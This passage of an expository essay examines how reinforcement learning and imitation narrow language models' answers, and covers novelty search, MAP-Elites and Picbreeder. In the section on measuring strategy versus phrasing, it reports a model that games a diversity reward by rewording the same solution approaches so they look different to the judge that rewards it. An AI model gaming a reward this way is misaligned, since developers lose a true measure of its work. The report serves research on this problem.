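where $a_i$ is the amount by which answer $i$'s reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two lullabies are equally good and earn 1, the model plays them 50% and 30% of the time, and everything else it plays earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so both lullabies have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is then $0.5\times0.2-0.3\times0.2=0.04$, and the commoner lullaby pulls ahead simply because it comes up more often.

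Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which overstates their result. As the failures disappear, the average approaches 1, both advantages shrink towards zero, and the drift becomes very slow. The drift also depends on the exact training rule. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check), Liu (2026) analyses a slightly different rule under which equally successful strategies keep their starting odds. Even so, chance can favour one of these strategies during real training, and nothing in $J$ corrects the imbalance.

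Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The new model $\pi$ then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. To find the best $\pi$, consider moving a little probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move helps, so the gain from adding a little probability, $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta$, must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

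$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

If two lullabies start with equal odds and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then with $\beta=0.02$ the new odds are $e^{0.1/0.02}=e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The first lullaby is now nearly certain to be chosen over the second, even though the difference in reward might reflect only a slight majority taste among the people who rated the tunes. With $\beta=0.2$ the odds would be only 1.6 to 1, but a penalty that strong also holds back improvements that developers want.

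*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the end. That is true, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. At odds of 148 to 1, someone who asks for sixteen lullabies has about a 10% chance of hearing the less likely one. The penalty also does not help answers that were rare to begin with, since two answers that earn the same reward keep their starting odds, however lopsided.

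### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion on a single reward. Real post-training stops earlier and has several stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how the variety of answers changed through those stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers also release the intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, including school mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions of value, and drew 16 answers to each prompt. To calculate their main measure, semantic diversity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distances between the lists.

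The versions follow three training routes from the same pretrained model. For the Think route, developers trained the model on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning. The Instruct route has the same stages but uses examples from more sources and starts from the Think model after its first stage. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

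| Route | Worked examples | Better and worse pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, not from reinforcement learning as the derivation above would suggest. A model that learns to reproduce the solutions of two similar teachers ends up with roughly their range, even without a reward. The pairs reduced variety much more on the Instruct route, where the model still had some left.

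The 93% figure somewhat overstates how well reinforcement learning preserves variety, because its rewards covered only some of the tasks. Stories, for example, had no reward, and the RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety there. A language model acting as judge rated their stories no better than the pretrained model's. Versions rewarded for working code kept 88% of their diversity on average, while the version rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99%. RL-Zero models were also much less capable, solving 50–61% of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

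Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data, but their comparison doesn't completely isolate the data. The Instruct examples differ from the Think examples in both format and source, and they are added after the Think training. The researchers did rule out the explanation that writing out a chain of reasoning makes the answers converge. When they made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks and the variety did not return.

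Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which a model is better off without. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in diversity among all answers with the drop among correct answers only. The removal of wrong answers accounted for more than 90% of the loss on one set of programming problems, 62% on another, and 36–43% in mathematics. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format, it accounted for about 17%, so most of the loss there was a narrowing among correct answers.

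A story has no correct answer, so this method can't be applied to story writing, where variety probably matters most. The semantic diversity of the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the judge preferred the new stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one bedtime story, but someone who wants sixteen to choose from gets much less variety.

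Narrowing also makes repeated attempts less useful. On school mathematics, choosing the most common of 16 answers added 24 points to the pretrained model's accuracy but only 0.4 to the Think model's. On questions designed to trigger popular misconceptions, the same method lowered every model's accuracy, because the models' answers agreed on the misconception. If conjectures are to be improved by criticism, 16 nearly identical ones are no more useful than one.

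### Different models with the same answers

Using several models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They scored pairs of answers for similarity, where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, and a smaller group of answers called it a weaver.

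Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores have no suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, though they describe that figure as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. So a high score often means only that both answers share a subject and style. The original study's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

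Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors by content and found the river in 90% of the original study's answers and the weaver in only 3%. The answers therefore do concentrate, but on one dominant idea, with a long tail of rare ones. Nobody has yet measured how varied people's answers to the same requests are. People might also often choose the river, since comparing time to a river dates back to Heraclitus.

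A narrow default would matter less if users could always get a different answer by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models still follow such requests after training. They trained three models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas where two reasonable choices express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions, even on subjects the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers call this default collapse. With more training, the models also got worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to.

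In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer expressed the view it had been asked to take. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. When the models answered in their own words, they kept the ability to argue for the other side for longer, but it eventually declined too.

The researchers made this training one-sided on purpose, so it doesn't show how much commercial models have lost. It does support part of Deutsch's argument, because pushing hard on one fixed preference reduced what a model could consider as well as what it chose. But further ordinary training partly reversed the damage.

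### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Sutton's defenders argue that reinforcement learning adds evaluation to a language model but little variation. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably seem unable to solve it if given one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the original no matter how many attempts both get.

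In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the successful answers to the hardest school problems the original model had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one answer with sound reasoning. They concluded that training had moved probability towards solutions the model could already produce, and away from some others. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, widened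 the range of problems a model could solve.

Liu claims to settle the question with a theorem. He treats a model as a mixture of strategies and training as a shift of probability among them. Suppose strategy A always solves the first two of three problems, strategy B always solves the third, and neither solves any others. A model that uses each half the time solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and almost 100% within ten. If training raises A's share to 99%, the first-attempt rate rises to 66%, but the ten-attempt rate falls to 70% because the model rarely uses B. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in the first-attempt rate must make some problem harder to solve.

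The proof helps explain the pattern, but it can't settle whether training adds abilities, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. It doesn't cover a model that learns a third strategy during training. Even with a fixed list, the theorem fails if some strategy is nearly as good as every specialist, since probability can then move to that strategy without making the model worse on any problem.

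In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided the improvement into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the limit when it was tight, and from reliability when there was enough room. The third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% of these successes held up.

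Other researchers have evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it strengthens simple skills until a model can combine them into chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside a network whose contribution to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training but significant by the end. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned from problems they had never solved, as long as the reward also gave credit for parts of a solution. This fits Deutsch's complaint that a bare mark carries very little information, although the remedy here was a more informative reward.

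The two sides disagree partly about what "could already do" means. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, so one can say that training only made it more reliable. But a test with a thousand attempts would almost certainly have missed the proof before training, and most people would call this a new ability. Mathematicians also build new proofs mostly out of familiar steps.

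The evidence so far suggests that common training recipes, applied to open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly concentrate a model's guesses on ones it could already make. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning has to work this way, and it clearly took AlphaGo well beyond its starting point. The Riemann proof that Alpöge found with Claude shows that language models can reach new results, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

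### Changing the examples or the reward

Olmo 3 lost most of its variety through imitation, so collecting examples from more sources can help. The Instruct model regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity when it moved from two teachers' solutions to broader data. But the later stages removed that gain, and Instruct ended up slightly less diverse than Think. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recommend using many teachers to soften the collapse, but think raising the final level of diversity will require changing the training method.

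Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, changes the reward. It divides the reward for each answer by how often that answer currently comes up. A lullaby that makes up half of the model's output has its reward doubled, and one that makes up a tenth has it multiplied by ten, so rare good answers catch up. Training then settles where the probability of each answer is proportional to its reward:

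$$p^*(y)=\frac{r(y)}{\sum_{y'}r(y')}.$$

With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, this gives 53% and 47%, compared with 148 to 1 in the earlier example. The team tried it on puzzles with several valid answers and measured the share of those answers a trained model could find. The share rose from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing shapes from their outlines, and from about 10% to 61% for logical rules. In a search for drug-like molecules under one demanding threshold, the method found 1,580 distinct candidates, while the standard method found 418.

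The method must recognize when two answers are the same. That is easy for a puzzle with a finite list of solutions, but sixteen stories will all differ in wording. Each makes up one sixteenth of the batch, so the scaling changes nothing until somebody decides which stories count as the same. Sampling in proportion to reward is also not always desirable. If a thousand dull tunes earn a reward of 0.1 each and ten superb ones earn 1.0 each, the model is ten times as likely to produce a dull tune as a superb one.

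Generative flow networks aim for the same proportions by treating probability as a flow through a branching system of partial answers. Training adjusts the flow until the amount entering each partial answer equals the amount leaving it, and the amount reaching each finished answer matches its reward. This usually requires extra networks or a separate estimate of the total reward. FlowRL, a version for language models, did no better than standard training on two of Sinha and colleagues' three puzzles, but this is weak evidence against it because they were testing it as a competitor to their own method.

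Dierking and colleagues suggest that developers specify how often each viewpoint should appear, then maximise reward while staying close to those shares. In their experiments, reward rose on one question about values, and the mix of views on another moved closer to the target. The method requires someone to choose the shares and a language model to judge which view each answer expresses. All of these methods keep a model's answers more varied, but none lets the system revise what counts as a good answer.

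### Variety of wording and variety of ideas

Most measures of variety reflect wording at least as much as ideas. During training, the Olmo 3 Think model's stories became more alike in meaning, but a measure of variety in their words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

The difference matters for methods that reward diversity directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, counted how many different approaches, such as algebra or geometry, appeared among 16 correct solutions to the same mathematics problem. A language model sorted the solutions and agreed with human labels 85% of the time. For a model with seven billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average from 1.96 approaches to 1.76. Three methods that add a reward for variety reduced it further, to between 1.51 and 1.57, though two of them slightly raised first-attempt accuracy.

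One of these methods rewarded differences in text, and the text became more varied during training. But 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. The model earned the extra reward mostly by rewording the same approaches, much as Wu and colleagues' accompanist avoided its penalty by using two chords.

Lee and colleagues then rewarded the model directly for using different approaches, with a second language model as the judge. An independent judge found fewer approaches than ordinary training produced. In one of these runs, variety fell by 18% according to the judge that supplied the reward, but by 38% according to the independent judge. The model was learning to produce solutions that looked different to the judge that rewarded it.

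For a fixed number of candidate solutions, the researchers got better results when the set covered more approaches, whether they chose the final answer by vote or with a scoring program. But nobody has yet found a reward that reliably produces such variety and that a model can't earn more easily by rewording the same approach.

### Asking for more than one answer

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings, such as asking for a poet's startling imagery or telling the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Most of their measures of variety rose under every rewording. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be chance, and the share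 of answers that nobody could assign to a clear idea roughly doubled. Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, but some of the added variety may come from answers being less clear.

Another kind of prompt asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A river may be the likeliest single metaphor for time, but a good list needs other metaphors too. Some of Schaeffer and colleagues' data suggest that lists bring out rarer ideas. A minority of the models answered a plain request for a metaphor with a list, and 26 of the 37 images of time in the data appeared only in these lists. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. The comparison is suggestive at best, because five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists and may simply be more inventive.

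The probabilities let a program pick from the list at random while still favouring the more typical answers. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would actually give each answer. A model trained towards favouring one lullaby over another by 148 to 1 might well write "60%" and "40%". Those inaccurate figures would be more useful than accurate ones to someone looking for a second lullaby, because the program would pick the less typical one more often.

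## Searching without a target

Varied guesses are of little use if the selection rule discards every guess that doesn't already resemble the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the selection rule. Their method, novelty search, selects candidates for being unlike earlier ones. In some of their experiments, it reached the goal far more often than a search that selected for closeness to it. These results are some of the best experimental support for the idea that a fixed target can hinder discovery.

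### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses some numbers that describe what a candidate does, which Lehman and Stanley call its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stops. The program then scores a candidate $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours on record:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

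Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour, and the record is the current population plus an archive of earlier finds. The program makes the next candidates by altering copies of the highest-scoring ones. A candidate that scores above a set threshold also enters the archive. The program checks whether any candidate has reached the goal only so that it can stop.

Suppose robots have already stopped 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 5 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its two nearest predecessors, so it scores 3.5. One that stops at 1.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest, so it scores 0.5. The program breeds from the robot at 5 metres and, if the threshold is 2, adds it to the archive. The next robot to stop there scores only 1.5, because one of its two nearest predecessors is now at the same spot. The same rule therefore rewards different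 behaviour as the search goes on. The archive also keeps the search from drifting back to places it has already explored, which a random walk would do.

### A maze that misleads a direct score

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that a small neural network steers through a maze. The robot has six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program called NEAT produces the networks, starting with very small ones and adding units and connections over generations. One version selected networks by how close to the goal the robot finished, another by how novel its finishing place was, and a third at random. The other settings were the same, and each run could try up to 250,000 networks. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

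| Maze | Distance to the goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end can therefore finish closer to the goal than one that has covered part of the real route. The stuck robot then gets the better distance score, so selection can eliminate networks that were on their way to a solution. Researchers call such a score deceptive. Under novelty search, a robot that finishes in a dead end scores well only until a few robots have finished there. After that, a robot has to finish somewhere else to score well, which in a walled maze eventually requires steering around the corners.

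Random selection did about as well as the distance score in the hard maze, so the score gave no useful guidance there. Novelty search must have supplied some guidance of its own, because random selection also removes the score's bad guidance yet rarely solved the maze. More structural variety among the networks would not have been enough either. NEAT already protects networks with unusual structures from competition, but networks with quite different structures can all drive into the same dead end.

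The researchers also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.0 metres on average, while selecting for distance produced robots that covered 2.9. The best robots from the two methods covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. Early controllers all fall over, so a distance score favours the ones that fall furthest. A controller that has begun to swing its legs in rhythm may fall sooner and score lower, even though walking depends on that rhythm.

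*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports independent tests, with 100 runs in an even more deceptive maze. The distance score and random selection never solved it, while novelty search solved it 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from the recent trend, solved it 67 times. The effect is therefore real, but researchers designed these mazes to mislead a distance score, so the results don't show how often direct scores fail on other problems. The walking robot is better evidence about that, and novelty search had a smaller advantage there.

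### Stepping stones and the best of each kind

A stepping stone is a discovery that later leads to something valuable but doesn't look like progress when it is made. Lehman and Stanley illustrate the idea with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. Escaping requires pushing the fingers together first, so a score based on how far apart they are would penalise the only move that works. People usually can't list the stepping stones to a hard goal in advance, so novelty search keeps whatever is different. Some of it may turn out to be useful.

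*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes another method, MAP-Elites, which keeps possible stepping stones while still selecting for quality. The user picks a score and a few features, and the program divides the possible feature values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. For lullabies, the score could be a listener's rating, and the features could be tempo and the number of different notes. The program places some random tunes in the grid, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of its tune, and measures the copy's features and score. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring tune.

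Suppose a slow five-note tune is rated 3.1, and the program makes a faster copy rated 2.9. A search for the single best lullaby would probably discard the copy. MAP-Elites compares it with the best fast five-note tune found so far, rated 2.4, and keeps the copy. A later change to the copy may produce something better than both the copy and the original. When a candidate for one cell produces a good candidate for another, Mouret and Clune call it goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search devoted to that cell. Their own experiments were preliminary, and they warned that the data might change.

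The grid grows quickly as features are added. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that the method needs a great many trials. They argue that the best candidates of different kinds tend to have a lot in common, and that a program can use this to search more efficiently. For example, good fast lullabies and good slow ones probably share many phrases. If Vassiliades and Mouret are right, a search that ignores quality gives up information that would help it find different kinds of candidates.

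### Breeding pictures on Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took a point's position and its distance from the centre, and output the colour at that point. A user looked at 15 pictures, picked one or more they liked, and received a new set of altered descendants (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). After as many rounds as they liked, users could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue from it. NEAT made the alterations, so the networks grew more complicated as pictures passed from person to person.

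Picbreeder opened in August 2007. After seven years it had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*. In the first three years, 88% of the published pictures descended from another published picture. On average, a picture went through some 130 generations of selection by earlier users and about 20 by the person who published it. Many showed recognisable things, such as faces, butterflies and cars. When Secretan and colleagues evolved networks for similar numbers of generations using random choices, the pictures resembled nothing familiar, so the users' choices were essential to producing recognisable pictures.

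These pictures often had unlikely ancestors. The site's best-known picture, a skull, appeared after 74 generations, and its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a later study in which AI agents did the breeding, traces a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

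Such changes of direction were easy on Picbreeder because each user could start a separate branch. Someone who noticed a car in a picture of a frog could follow it up at once, without persuading anyone else. An earlier site, the Living Image Project, pooled its visitors' votes to choose each generation's parents, and it got through only 25 generations in 14 months.

A picture's rating helped predict whether it was worth breeding from. Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated offspring as the average picture. But most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so if the site had kept only top-rated pictures, it would have lost many ancestors of later ones.

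Picbreeder had no common target, but some users arrived with a particular picture in mind and often found the site frustrating. All users had tastes and could change their minds about what to look for, so the experiment is much better evidence about what people can do with a program that supplies variations than about what the program could do alone.

### Setting the pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six of the pictures into targets. They used the same kind of networks and the same evolutionary program, but replaced the users with a score for similarity to the target. They made 20 runs for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run. The last two columns compare the number of connections in the original network with the average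 in the successful reruns.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful reruns | Original connections | Rerun connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | none |

Each failed run tried 4.5 million pictures. The 74 generations that led to the skull involved about 1,100 pictures, and all the site's users together had seen roughly two million by the time of the 2011 paper.

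Woolley and Stanley tested whether a poor measure of similarity explained the failures by giving the program the correct wiring for the simplest target, so that it only had to adjust five weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, which suggests that the measure was not the problem. They also argue that a better measure would make the search less likely to succeed. For about seven generations, the ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a score that measured resemblance to an eye more accurately would rate them lower. In the one successful rerun, the program improved the picture piece by piece, adding a little structure each time, and took 4,840 generations.

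A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers chose the targets after Picbreeder's users had found them. The users bred the skull once, and nothing suggests that they would find it again if the site started over. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, but they answer that the site's real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures of one kind or another. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The two methods had different tasks, so the reruns show that this program is bad at reaching a chosen picture, while Picbreeder shows that open search is good at finding something worth having.

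### The same skull from two networks

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can reach the skull directly. It calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights together. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network whose skull looks identical to Picbreeder's. Gradient descent failed until they rearranged the original wiring into regular layers. The earlier reruns therefore did not reach the skull because they pursued it through random changes that each had to increase the resemblance, not because they had a target.

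The two networks were very different inside. Each unit has some level of activity at every point of the picture, so researchers can draw that activity as a picture too. In Picbreeder's network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in Picbreeder's network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. Changing a weight in the trained network generally distorted the whole picture in a meaningless way.

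Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as left-right symmetry, through several unconnected mechanisms. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a unified factored representation. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) had already reported this factored organisation in many Picbreeder networks. For instance, the size of an apple and the angle of its stem could vary separately.

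This matters for conjecture because a new idea often changes one thing and keeps the rest. Someone who wants a laughing skull can get it from Picbreeder's network by changing the mouth, but would have to start almost from scratch with the other network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem in causal terms, where two networks can behave identically in every observed case and still respond differently to an intervention.

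It is much less certain that large models have this problem. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model used separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. Six trials on an old model are thin evidence, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models. They reply that a network can be fractured and still give perfect answers, as the skull shows. That is true, but it means good behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, so researchers have to test it by looking inside large models or by changing them.

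The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having a target. Picbreeder's networks grew from small ones, and people chose which to keep, while the trained network had a fixed size and no human selection. Woolley and Stanley's reruns partly address this, because their networks did grow, and the successful ones still needed more connections than the originals. But those reruns also lacked human selection, and people tend to pick symmetrical pictures, so symmetry might come from the users' taste as much as from the lack of a target. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent must always produce fractured networks.

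Two later papers look for better organisation while keeping the target. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, find that wiring and the number of layers strongly affect this organisation. When they kept Picbreeder's sparse wiring and retrained the weights, some of the symmetry returned. They also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left units with clearer patterns.

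To measure the result, the researchers changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. No weights passed this test in networks that standard pruning methods had reduced to the same size. With the new method, 5% to 7% passed in the weakest version, and more passed with better training algorithms. The test is rather lenient, because a weight that does nothing would also pass, but this was equally true for all the methods.

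Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, change the score instead. The team includes Lehman and Stanley, who both worked on the original skull comparison. They train a second network to compress the activity of the first one's units and then reconstruct it, which is easier when the activity follows a regular pattern. The first network then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

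where $L_{\text{task}}$ is its error on the task, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the second network's reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets how much regularity counts. The second network learns mainly from the activity it already reconstructs well. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns, and the first network would no longer have a reason to tidy them up.

A network trained with the extra term to draw Picbreeder's butterfly developed visibly more regular units. The team also tried the method on arithmetic with remainders, which networks usually memorise from examples long before they can solve new problems. With the extra term, the typical network learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, a standard technique that keeps weights small. The reduction in computation is smaller because each step also involves the second network.

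These results are a strong reason to doubt that good internal organisation requires open-ended search. The butterfly was a fixed target throughout, and only the scoring changed. Open-ended search still contributed indirectly, because the researchers got the idea of rewarding regularity from Picbreeder's networks.

### When giving up the target helps

Novelty search has no target, but it has a fixed objective, because the designer decides which differences count and the program can't revise that decision. Deutsch's reply to the regress of standards is that people revise each standard using other standards, which novelty search can't do. The robot can't start to rate an elegant route as more interesting than a new finishing place. In MAP-Elites, the user fixes both the features and the score. Of the systems described here, only Picbreeder had standards that could change as it ran, and they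 changed because people supplied them.

The results of novelty search depend heavily on which differences the designer chooses to measure. Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that two robots in opposite corners of the maze could count as the same. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. A crude description did far less harm if it kept distant places apart and so didn't hide the stepping stones to the goal. When the program recorded only which of 16 squares a robot finished in, the search took about three times as long but could still solve the maze.

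Novelty search almost always failed when two outer walls were removed, because a robot could keep scoring highly by driving to new spots in the empty space outside. A program that composed tunes purely for novelty would have the same problem, since nearly all possible tunes are noise. Mouret and Clune say that novelty search works badly when the space of behaviours is very large. Lehman and Stanley's results seem to contradict this, because the search was not significantly slower when they described each robot by 400 numbers, recording its position 200 times along its route. But the walls still limited where the robot could go, and NEAT's simple early networks couldn't produce very erratic routes. So the length of the description probably matters less than how easily a candidate can be different without being good.

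Designers can reduce the wandering by bringing back some standard of quality. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that pass some basic test. They also describe a later replication of the maze experiment in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) adds a person who can pick out candidates that look promising.

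Many goals can be reached by pursuing them directly. Pretraining optimizes a fixed score for predicting text and has produced very capable language models. Gradient descent reproduced the skull when given it as a target. Lehman and Stanley themselves doubt that novelty search suits tasks such as sorting pictures into categories, where there are endless new ways to be wrong. They also warn against reading their results as proof that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective, and they recommend using an ordinary score to fine-tune a solution once the search has found one.

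Searching without a target is most promising when the obvious score leads into dead ends and the problem limits how much solutions can differ, as walls and gravity limit what a robot can do. It also suits a designer who would be happy with any of many good results, as Picbreeder's users mostly were. Someone who needs a particular result and has a score that improves along most routes to it should aim for that result.

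Running the same search with random selection can help a designer judge whether a score leads into dead ends, which is often hard to know beforehand. In the medium maze, the distance score succeeded in all 40 runs and random selection in 21, so the score was worth following, even though novelty search needed only a third as many trials. In the hard maze, random selection did as well as the score. On a very difficult problem, both may fail every time, and the designer would then need to check where the failed candidates ended up. If they stopped in the same few places, a score for novelty is probably worth trying.

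## Telling the interesting from the merely new

A program that picks 32 notes at random will practically never produce the same tune twice, but most listeners would lose interest after two or three. Novelty search avoids this problem only when something, such as the walls of a maze, limits how different candidates can be. Without such a limit, an agent that explores without a target needs some way to tell what is interesting from what is merely new. Researchers have tried measuring how much the agent is learning and, more recently, asking a language model what people would find interesting.

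### Why surprise is a poor guide

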